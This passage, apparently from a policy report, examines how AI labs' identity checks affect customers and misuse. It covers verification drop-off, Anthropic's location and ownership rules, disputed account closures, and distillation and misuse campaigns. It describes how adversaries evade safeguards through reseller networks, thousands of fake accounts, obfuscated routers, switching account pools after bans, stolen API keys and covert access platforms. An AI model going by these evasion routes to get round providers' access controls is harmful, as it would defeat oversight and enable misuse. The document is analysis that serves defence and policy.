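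Pornhub's owner, Aylo, reports even larger losses. Cooke and Bain (2024) put the fall in Louisiana traffic at about 80% in *Protecting Minors Online*, a brief to a Canadian parliamentary committee. They also described a 2022 test in France, where Pornhub asked some visitors to prove their age. Visitors could choose among six methods, including an ID scan, a credit card and an email address, but more than 99% did not verify. Cooke wrote on behalf of Aylo and Bain for the private equity firm that owns it. Both wanted age checks done on people's devices, so they had a reason to make checks by websites look unworkable. The French figure is still useful as an extreme case, in which people paid nothing, badly wanted privacy and could easily switch to a free alternative.

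Neither search data nor a site's own traffic can follow a person from one site to another. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could do so because they had browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users. A user's recorded home state stayed the same even when they switched on a VPN. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it was still available. Before the restrictions, people spent about half of their time on the 25 biggest adult sites at sites that later ignored the laws. Of every 50 hours they had spent at the sites that complied:

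- 30 hours continued through VPNs
- 10 hours moved to sites that ignored the laws
- 10 hours stopped

Excluding VPN use, half of the lost time moved to rival sites and half was not replaced. The researchers inferred the VPN share by attributing to VPNs all the time people still spent on sites that had restricted access. Their data also missed private browsing and came mostly from desktop computers.

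An AI lab's identity check would be harder to get around, because a VPN can make someone in Utah appear to be in Nevada but can't supply a passport. If every visitor to Pornhub had needed to show ID, some of those 30 hours would presumably have gone to rival sites or been lost altogether. But switching AI models takes more work than opening a different video site, at least for a business that has built software around one model. Most people would also be less embarrassed to have their name linked to a coding assistant.

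In Britain, the main competitors had to run checks too. In July 2025 the media regulator, Ofcom, began requiring adult sites to verify users' ages. TechStory reported that Pornhub and XVideos each lost 47% of their British traffic in about two weeks, and that a third site, xHamster, lost 39%. These figures are uncertain, because the article's own daily averages for Pornhub, 3.2 million visits before and 2 million after, imply a fall of about 38%. Even the smaller fall suggests that a rule covering every site may not keep customers if some sites ignore it or customers can use a VPN to appear to be abroad.

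Identity checks could also lose cloud companies some foreign business. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, directed the US Commerce Department to make these companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued for covering the largest domestic customers too. They expected the burden to be limited, because few customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model and cloud companies already have billing details that could help verify identity. But they warned that AI work could move to countries with looser oversight unless other governments adopted similar rules. They also thought American providers might find it harder to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

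### Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on its most popular websites. They used their resident registration number, a 13-digit national ID, and could still post under a nickname. The law covered 37 websites at first and 153 from 2009.

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim) compared posts on two political forums before and after the law, using the same months of the previous year as a control, and found no link between the law and how much people participated. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2013) found that participation dipped at first but that the law had no long-term effect.

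This seems to contradict the results from Louisiana, but most Korean users had nothing new to do. Large sites already asked for the number at sign-up, so existing members counted as verified. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, the government had asked four major web portals to help develop real-name registration as early as 2003. The Korean studies therefore mostly measured how people reacted to a law that tied their posts to their identity, not to the effort of a new check or the risk of failing one. Few people seem to have stopped posting for that reason alone. If the same is true of AI users, a lab could keep many of them by making its check quicker and more reliable. But Koreans had few other large domestic sites to move to, whereas someone who dislikes one lab's check can use another lab's model.

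The people who did move may have been the ones the law was meant to restrain. The law did not apply to foreign sites, and Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* describes abusive commenters posting on foreign news sites instead. Researchers disagreed about how much the law improved behaviour. Poynter (2012) reported that a study by the Korean regulator found malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, while Cho and Kim found that swearing and slander fell significantly among frequent posters. South Korea later abandoned the law because it restricted free speech.

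### Waiting for permission

A lab can easily miss delays, because a customer who has passed every check the lab knows about may still not be using the model. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer researchers AI models or computing power, six of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply, and five admitted only certain types of institution. Two AI-assisted readings of the terms found that eight or nine programmes did not make clear whether a successful applicant could start work without further permission from their university.

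Lavinda, a chemist, also documented one such wait. An AI provider had awarded Lavinda's team a 25-seat workspace. Under university policy, staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products, so Lavinda asked whether the team could use the workspace with public scientific information. Eighteen days after the system created a ticket, nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university had still not replied when the study came out.

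One case can't show how common such waits are, and here the university caused the delay. But a lab's own checks could cause the same kind of delay. When OpenAI asks a company for proof that an applicant is authorized to act on its behalf, the applicant may have to find someone willing to sign, and in a large organization that person may want to consult a lawyer first.

A lab can easily underestimate these waits if it averages only those that have ended. That average leaves out a request still open after 18 days, so it misses the longest delays. Lavinda recommends that programmes publish the share of awards that lead to use and how long that takes. Seven of the ten programmes reported nothing about use or results.

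### Who leaves and who stays

Casual users are probably the most likely to abandon an identity check because, like the visitors in Pornhub's French test, they lose little by leaving. Privacy-minded users may leave even if they value the product, especially if they worry that someone will steal their stored ID. People without an accepted document can't pass even if they want to.

Firms that already depend on a model have much more reason to keep trying to verify, because switching would mean rewriting and retesting their software, and their customers might notice a difference in quality. One of the developers on OpenAI's forum added a second owner to the account just to get a new verification link, and another, who reported being unable to verify for months, was still asking for help.

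The share of customers lost can therefore be larger than the share of revenue lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 are casual users worth $20 each and 100 represent firms worth $2,820 each. The average customer is worth $300, as in the earlier example. If 30% of the casual users and 2% of the firms give up, the lab loses 27% of its applicants but only about $11,000, less than 4% of its revenue. The loss would be larger if some of the casual users who gave up would later have introduced the model at work.

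Valuable customers don't escape false rejection in this way. If a check refused 10.5% of each group, the rate for the best product in the GSA study, and allowed no retries, the lab would lose 105 customers instead of 272, but it would lose nearly three times as much money, about $31,500.

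## What a verified identity proves and what it does not

Passing an identity check is good evidence of a customer's name and date of birth. But access rules usually depend on other facts, such as where the customer lives, who owns their employer or how they intend to use the model.

### Six facts an access rule may depend on

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Fact | Evidence for it | What an ID and a selfie contribute | Further check, and what it costs the customer |
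|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A government ID and a matching face | Most of what a lab needs, unless the ID is a good forgery | Comparison with official records, usually with no extra work |
| Nationality | A passport or, in many countries, a national identity card | A passport shows one nationality, but a driver's licence usually shows none | A passport requirement, which takes minutes for people who have one and weeks for people who don't |
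| Place of residence | A residence permit, tax record or recent utility bill | Little, because a passport rarely shows a current address and a licence may show an old one | Proof of address, which takes about ten minutes but is hard for students and new arrivals |
| Who owns the customer's company | Share registers, followed up to the people at the top | Nothing | A documented list of owners, which takes an hour for a two-person firm and perhaps weeks for one with investors in several countries |
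| Purpose | The customer's job and employer, and what they do with the model | Nothing directly, though a named person has more to lose | A written application, a reference and monitoring, which cost days of waiting and some privacy |
| Who is at the keyboard | A login that only one person can use | Evidence of who was there during the check | A separate login for each person and repeated checks, which interrupt work briefly each time |

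Customers can often choose whether a lab learns their nationality. Anthropic doesn't require a passport, so someone who doesn't want to reveal a citizenship can show a driver's licence instead. A person with two passports can show whichever is less likely to draw scrutiny. A lab could require a passport and ask about other nationalities, but it couldn't easily catch someone who left one out.

Residence is also different from location. A Parisian on holiday in Moscow lives in France but is in Russia. A lab can estimate location from the internet address behind each login without asking the customer for anything, though a VPN can disguise that address. A utility bill is better evidence of residence, but it doesn't show where the customer is this week.

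### Anthropic's location and ownership rules

Anthropic's published rule for individuals depends on their location. In 2025 its help pages described Claude.ai as available only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. Its Supported Regions Policy lists those regions, which do not include Russia or China. Anthropic's consumer terms require individuals to follow this policy, and its Commercial Terms require the same of business customers and their users.

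Anthropic said it added an ownership rule in September 2025 because a location rule alone let a Chinese company use Claude through a subsidiary in another country. The ownership rule covers firms majority-owned from unsupported regions and any other organization whose ownership puts it under the control of such a region. It also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder.

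A Claude ban that Russian media reported as new in November 2026 appears to have been existing policy. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026; "Anthropic tightened Claude access rules for Russian companies") reported that from 12 November Anthropic would cut off organizations under Russian control from Claude.ai, the API and cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's Supported Regions page with its May version and found no changes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the update a clarification of its existing policy.

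As Meduza summarizes the rules, they exclude:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees wherever they are
- companies in which people or organizations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

The 2025 announcement gave majority ownership by companies as its example, whereas this version also counts individual owners. The exact wording matters for someone like a Russian programmer who has emigrated to Lisbon and owns all of her start-up. Her company can use Claude if the rule depends on where an owner lives, but not if it depends on where an owner comes from. Meduza writes of owners "from" unsupported regions and EconoTimes of owners "there", so the press summaries don't make clear which test applies.

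### The rules applied to hard cases

A Singapore company whose majority owner is in China is ineligible, even if its registration is valid and its Singaporean director has a genuine passport. Those documents are all that Anthropic tells a business to have ready.

To find out who controls a customer, a lab needs a beneficial-ownership check, which traces a company to the people who ultimately own or control it. This can be hard even when nobody lies. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which in turn owns 60% of a Singapore company. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese firm 36% of the Singapore company, less than half. But the Chinese firm can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the Singapore company's other owners, so the Chinese firm controls both. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as majority ownership, so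 it probably excludes the Singapore company, but a lab that only multiplied percentages would let it in. A lab could also miss a Chinese investor who owns 40% of a company and has a contractual right to appoint its chief executive.

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends requiring AI resellers and business customers all the way down the chain to disclose their beneficial owners. The think tank had mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers set up subsidiaries across borders to get around restrictions in any one country. The paper also recommends tracking the officers and owners of restricted firms, because spyware founders often reappeared at new companies. Both proposals would make a lab's checks more informative but also create work for honest companies with complicated structures. To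 sign up with one lab, a start-up with a dozen foreign investors might have to ask each of them for documents, while a rival lab asked only for a registration number.

American labs disagree about whether Chinese ownership should disqualify a customer. According to the Atlantic Council, Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation, and OpenAI admits some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. One lab could therefore accept a Singapore company that another forbids, and a beneficial-ownership check would not settle the disagreement.

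A Chinese citizen employed by an American firm in Chicago can use Claude under Anthropic's published rules because she is in a supported country and her employer is eligible. She can't use it while visiting her parents in Shanghai for two weeks, although her identity and job haven't changed. A nationality rule would exclude her in Chicago too. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a rule of this kind, which the US government issued in June 2026. If she works through her employer's account, a lab may never see her passport. It could ask the employer to confirm her citizenship, which would spare her another document upload but would make the lab rely on the employer's records.

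An American who plans to defraud pensioners can pass every test of identity, nationality, residence and ownership. His verified name doesn't show what he intends, though it may deter him, because it gives the police a lead and helps a lab recognize him if he returns after a ban. A lab can ask his purpose, as banks do, but he can lie. What he asks the model to do is better evidence, so rules against misuse such as fraud depend mostly on monitoring. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) describes its focus as "how" people use the company's products, and a dedicated team looks for violations.

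Labs sometimes check a customer's purpose before giving access to their models' riskiest abilities. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Suppose a security firm passes this kind of vetting and its twelve testers then share one login. The firm is real and its purpose is legitimate, but the lab can't tell which tester sent a request. If the firm hires an unvetted contractor, he gets the same abilities as everyone else. The lab could require a separate login for each tester, which would mean some extra administration for the firm whenever someone joined or left. This would only work if login security stopped testers from sharing their accounts.

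### Closures after passport checks

The remaining hard case is a Russian passport holder in New Zealand, and someone in this position says Anthropic closed his account. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), he wrote on Reddit that he was living there on a four-year visa and used Claude for work and personal projects. He said that when Persona asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport and immediately lost access, two days after Anthropic had charged him for his subscription. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) adds that he had neither citizenship nor permanent residency in New Zealand, and that he received no explanation or warning.

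Meduza reported similar closures among users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia. One user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, saying that automated systems had found many signals of Usage Policy violations on his account and that staff had reviewed them. It did not say what the violations were. Another user said he could export his old chats but could not get his account back on appeal.

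Holders of Chinese passports have reported mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a subscriber who said his Chinese passport passed review but Anthropic later revoked his access. Another reported passing on 31 October, then losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Others said they had shown Chinese passports and were still using Claude.

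All of these reports come from users, and Anthropic has confirmed only its general rules on checks, bans and locations. When Meduza reported the closures in late October, the company had not commented on them, and its regional policy did not mention nationality or citizenship. Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the closures, and the letter's authenticity is also unconfirmed.

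One possible explanation is that Anthropic refuses some nationalities without saying so. But some users kept access after showing Chinese passports, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban every passport from an unsupported country.

Another possible explanation is that the account was under suspicion before the user uploaded the passport. EconoTimes reports that logging in from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Russians living abroad use Claude and that Anthropic flags 20 of them because they once logged in from Moscow. If it checks only those 20 and closes their accounts, all 20 can truthfully report losing access right after uploading a Russian passport. The other 980 would have no closure to report, so the complaints would look the same as they would under a nationality ban.

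Anthropic might also treat a Russian passport as evidence that someone lives in Russia unless another document shows otherwise. This would fit the users' claim, reported by Meduza, that the bans affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit in another country. In that case, the man in New Zealand might have kept his account by showing a local driver's licence, if he had one.

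Earlier account closures are easier to explain because the published rules exclude people in Russia and employees of Russian companies wherever they live. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* ("Claude AI users in Russia complained about blocked accounts", 2026) reported a wave of closures that began on 1 October. Roman Maresov, who heads e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, was among those affected.

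Anthropic could help outsiders choose between these explanations by publishing how often it closes accounts with similar warning signs but different passports. By 12 November it had not released total numbers of checks or closures, according to EconoTimes. The new Usage Policy may also make closures harder to interpret. Rijo notes that the old version allowed Anthropic to suspend customers if it learned of a violation, whereas the new one requires only a suspicion.

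### The dispute over nationality

People can't choose where they were born, and most can't easily change their citizenship. If Anthropic did close the New Zealand user's account because of his passport, it punished him for something that he couldn't control and that wasn't evidence of misuse. Some Russians abroad left because they opposed their government, and a nationality ban would treat them the same as that government's agents. People could also lose work, for example if a developer lost access to a coding tool halfway through a project.

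The security reply is that governments can pressure their citizens. Anthropic made a similar argument about companies to defend its ownership rule, and that argument could extend to individuals. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires both citizens and organizations to assist state intelligence work, and a government can threaten an emigrant's relatives at home. So an honest person with a clean record may still become a risk.

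This reply shows that pressure is possible, but Anthropic gives no figures on how often it happens. The break-even rule from earlier can show how much the frequency matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 applicants with a certain passport is an adversary, ten times the rate assumed for applicants in general, and that refusing all of them prevents half of the adversaries' harm. The lab loses every legitimate applicant in the group instead of 10% of them. If a customer is still worth $300 and a check costs $2, the ban is worthwhile only if the average adversary would do more than about $603,000 of harm. For an ordinary identity check that prevents the same share of harm, the threshold is about $64,000. Neither figure includes what legitimate applicants lose when the lab refuses them.

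A ban on certain passports might also stop fewer adversaries than expected. An intelligence service can recruit someone with a different passport or give its own officer a false one, while an ordinary emigrant usually has only a passport from his home country.

### Whether residence or ownership would work better

For individuals, residence seems a better test than nationality. The Russian police can reach someone who lives in Moscow but mostly can't reach someone in Auckland. People can also change where they live more easily than their citizenship, although many can't afford to move. A residence rule still excludes innocent people, including dissidents who have stayed in Russia, but so does Anthropic's existing location rule.

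The lab would have to ask the same group of passport holders for proof of their address. Suppose 20% of the legitimate ones gave up, and forged utility bills halved the share of harm that the check prevented, from 50% to 25%. The break-even harm would still be about $248,000, less than half the figure for the ban. The ban would be better only if the average adversary in the group would do more than about $960,000 of harm, because the extra harm it prevented would then outweigh the loss of extra customers. A lab might believe that if it feared its model could help with a biological weapon, but it would be harder to believe about a chatbot with ordinary abilities.

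For companies, ownership is a better basis for restricting access than the nationality of whoever opens the account. Copying a model takes money, computing power and staff, which a company is more likely to have than an individual emigrant. A majority owner can also order a subsidiary to hand over what it has collected. A company excluded because of its owners can find new ones, though this may be difficult. But an ownership rule excludes Singaporean employees who have done nothing wrong and firms whose Chinese owners have no connection to the state. Its benefit also depends on catching companies that hide their owners, and some firms have reportedly found ways around these rules.

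Anthropic's published rules already work roughly like this, using location for individuals and ownership for companies, so the fairness dispute is mainly about whether the company follows them. Anthropic could reduce the harm by telling a flagged user which fact it doubts and accepting a visa, lease or payslip before closing the account. It has an appeal form, but users can't easily choose the right evidence if Anthropic didn't name the problem in its letter. Labs have a reason to keep their warning signs secret, since a distiller could learn to avoid them, but asking someone to prove that he lives in New Zealand would reveal very little about those signs.

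## How far identity checks stop misuse and copying

The worked example assumed that a check prevents half the harm adversaries would do. The real share depends on who the adversary is, how they reach the model, and whether they could do the same harm with another model.

### Four ways a check can help

An identity check makes accounts harder to get. Without one, a banned user needs only a new email address and perhaps a new phone number to return. If the lab asks for ID, the user also needs a document in someone else's name and someone whose face matches it. If the lab accepts each document for only one account, a person who wants 1,000 accounts needs documents from 1,000 people.

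A check can also deter people who would have used their own names and who fear that the lab or the police will trace them. It makes bans last longer, because the lab can refuse a person instead of an account. It also helps investigators link accounts. If two accounts share a document or a face, the lab can close both after finding misuse on one.

The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

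| Adversary | Higher price | Fear of being traced | Lasting bans | Linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Often enough to stop him | Strong | Strong, because he has one face and few documents | Rarely needed |
| Criminal group | A business expense | Weak if it uses other people's names | Moderate, because each ban costs it an identity | Useful |
| Rival company | Small compared with the cost of training a model | Weak if it is abroad | Weak while resellers supply new accounts | Very useful, because it needs many accounts |
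| State | Negligible | Weak | Weak, because it can issue genuine documents | Useful if its officers are careless |

Identity checks work best against amateurs, who have been the least dangerous group, though that may be changing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker and several individual criminals who each attacked many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If a model supplies the skill, stopping an amateur prevents more harm than it used to. But the hacker used stolen API keys, so a check on new customers would not have stopped him.

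### The distillation campaigns

Adversarial distillation is the best-documented case because labs can count the exchanges (a prompt and the model's answer). In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide scores for training its own model.

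The labs got access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with unrelated customers' requests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

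OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. In a memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo described the new methods as ways to evade OpenAI's defences. Google tracked more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and replicate the reasoning of its Gemini models, which its systems countered automatically, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

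The numbers then grew. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing far more to Alibaba and had new figures for other firms:

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
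|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Better detection may explain part of the increase, but most of this traffic came after Anthropic announced its ID checks in April. Those checks covered only some users, which left plenty of accounts available. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. It is unclear how many of Alibaba's accounts faced a check, so the figures don't show that checks fail when applied.

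In the February cases, Anthropic could link many of the accounts without identity documents, using IP addresses, request metadata and, for DeepSeek, shared payment methods. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The company now tries to attribute a whole network to one organization before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one. An ID could provide another link only if the person who showed it had some connection to the organization using the account.

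### What an account costs and what it yields

The 24,000 accounts in the February report produced about 670 exchanges each. If an identity check had added $50 to the price of each account (an invented figure), the three labs would have paid $1.2 million more in total, or about 7.5 cents per exchange. CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $300 million, the extra $1.2 million is 0.4% of that cost. Even at $500 per account, a lab would save money if the copied answers cut the cost of one run by more than 4%.

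The extra cost per exchange is the extra price of an account divided by the number of exchanges it yields before a ban, so it rises if the lab catches each account sooner. The next table shows what the check would add to the cost of collecting 16 million exchanges.

| Extra price per account | 670 exchanges before a ban | 67 exchanges | 7 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.2 million | $12 million | $110 million |
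| $500 | $12 million | $120 million | $1.1 billion |

An identity check and a monitoring system each make the other more effective. The check adds little to a campaign's cost if bans are slow, and fast bans add little if new accounts are nearly free. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies, but its main recommendations did not include ID checks.

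The table may overstate the cost to the distiller, because a reseller can spread the price of an account over all its customers. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, listed a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. On the other hand, each identity might cost more as a network needs more of them, because finding 24,000 people willing to lend a passport is presumably much harder than finding 50.

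### Why checks leak

A lab can check only the customers it deals with. CNAS traces who in the supply chain can see evidence of identity, such as an account's email address, billing details and payment method:

| Route to the model | Who can see the customer's identity | What the lab sees |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own API | The lab | The account details, the prompts and where the requests come from |
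| A cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock | The cloud company | Little or nothing |
| A commercial routing service such as OpenRouter | The routing service | The prompts, under the service's own credentials |
| Routing software that customers run themselves | Only the customer | The prompts, under whatever credentials the customer supplies |
| An unauthorized reseller | The reseller, if anyone | The prompts, under bought or stolen credentials |

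The gap at cloud companies comes partly from a privacy promise that honest customers value. Amazon guarantees that it does not share users' inputs or the model's outputs with the companies that made the models, and a hospital might choose Bedrock for that reason. But if a distiller splits requests between a lab's API and two cloud platforms, each company sees only part of the campaign. US law on stored communications also restricts what companies can tell one another about customers, and CNAS says it is unsettled how that law applies to sharing warning signs across the industry.

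The unauthorized resellers, which CNAS calls transfer stations, form a mature market. They advertise on Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao, and the largest seller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. CNAS scanned the internet for two widely used Chinese-made programs that help resellers manage accounts and billing, and found disproportionately many copies running in Hong Kong and Singapore. Most of the demand comes from developers and researchers in China who want help with ordinary tasks such as coding or translation and can't buy access directly. Their payments sustain the networks that distillers use. A stricter regional ban could therefore send the resellers more customers, although it would also raise their costs.

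Some labs don't need their own account to collect a model's answers. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect users' conversations. An identity check on the service's customers would find real people with legitimate purposes, and MiniMax could still keep the answers they received.

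Identity checks can also miss overseas affiliates, because only an ownership check reveals a subsidiary's parent. Listed Chinese technology companies have created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier US designations, according to research that Just Security cites. A lab that checked ownership once a year could easily miss these subsidiaries.

### How much copying matters

The value of stopping distillers depends on how much they gain, and experts disagree most about this. CNAS considers distillation a strategic threat. It argues that this lets Chinese labs get around their shortage of advanced chips, because American computers generate the training data. Chinese security agencies already use models from DeepSeek and other developers, so copied abilities could be used for cyberattacks or surveillance. CNAS also points out that the labs are capable firms in a highly competitive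 market and would be unlikely to spend so much on distillation if it didn't help them.

The NSA, CISA and FBI go further, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. That is reasonable evidence that the companies value the data, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it.

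CNAS offers a more direct comparison, with the data used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. R1 had used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the training stage where a model imitates good answers. DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges, so if its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, less than R1 used in that stage. An even split would have given each of the three firms about eight times R1's amount, even on the low estimate.

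*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) uses the same gap to question the threat. It argues that DeepSeek made some of China's most powerful models with far fewer exchanges than its rivals, so distillation may have contributed little. This argument has weakened since its publication in July. Anthropic has now attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of that month, and the American agencies describe campaigns by DeepSeek since late 2024 that also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. The 150,000 exchanges were evidently a small part of what DeepSeek collected.

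His broader point still stands, because nobody outside the Chinese labs can measure the contribution directly. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from a lab caring more about coding. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, also accepts that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to copying.

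Smaller experiments suggest that distillation does help. According to CNAS, the research group Epoch AI found that it meaningfully improved a model's scores on specific benchmarks. Anthropic says its research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs harvested. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but also better access to the relevant model than anyone else.

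Chinese commentators reject these accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and notes that distillation is common across the industry. Beijing has also rejected the American agencies' claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

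Lambert agrees that distillation is common and thinks the phrase "distillation attack" confuses a standard technique with API abuse. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, he worries that hasty laws could cut American academics and small companies off from Chinese open-weight models. He also relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that American labs may benefit from Chinese labs' dependence on copying. A Chinese lab that always copies never learns the techniques it would need to take the lead, so cutting it off might help the US for a few years and then produce a stronger rival. This argument is speculative, since a lab can copy and do its own research at the same time, but if it is right, even a perfectly effective identity check might not preserve the American lead for long.

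Lambert and Sokhansanj mostly object to new property rights in a model's answers and to restrictions on open models, and neither defends fake accounts. Lambert wants labs to be able to sell access without leaking what they meant to hide, and Sokhansanj thinks policy should focus on fraudulent access and the networks that disguise it. Checking suspicious accounts fits both positions. The dispute matters more if a lab checks everyone, because the lab can justify losing 10% of its honest customers only if the copying it prevents is worth a great deal.

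### Cyberattacks

Documented cases of an identity check preventing an attack are hard to find, partly because someone who quits at the selfie step never reveals what they were planning. Anthropic says it can require ID when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. It has not published figures showing how many dangerous users this removed.

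Cases where checks would not have helped are easier to identify. In one, criminals apparently connected to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a real business's AI API key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A stricter sign-up check would have added work for the business without affecting the thieves, but a limit on where the key worked or an alert about unusual use might have stopped them.

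Identity checks look more promising against a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio got its access through resellers and used many throwaway organizations. Requiring a real person's ID for each organization would have made the operation more expensive and might have helped Anthropic link the organizations sooner. But the studio already paid people to appear on live video calls to convince its victims, so it could probably have found someone to take a selfie for an ID check.

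A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. The group rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. A state that can do this can also obtain a convincing identity, so a check would at most delay it or give investigators another clue.

### Biological research

Anthropic's biology cases suggest that identity can matter even when a model's filters work. One case began with a request involving a grant proposal for research at a military institute that would have made a virus progressively more harmful in animals. The filters blocked every related exchange. When Anthropic investigated, it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned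 within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

If Anthropic had required ID for every new subscription, the operator would have needed new people to sign up, as well as new names. That might have slowed the operator's return, but it would not have closed every route to Claude. The platform's users kept reaching the model through business services that retain no record of what customers ask, so Anthropic had little to investigate there.

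In another case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including a scientist who spent about an hour drafting a grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's ID would have identified the reseller, not the scientist. Because the work's purpose was to weaken a virus, Anthropic did not block it, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

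Filters can't resolve such cases from the text alone, since a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, backed by evidence about the account and the institution. The case for identity checks is stronger here than for distillation campaigns, because there are few legitimate customers, their employers can vouch for them, and most would rather answer questions than lose the tool. The checks still need to cover more than a passport, because the scientists in these cases had real names and some had credible institutions.

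Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a check that shut out all 35 would mostly stop harmless work.

### When adversaries can use an open-weight model

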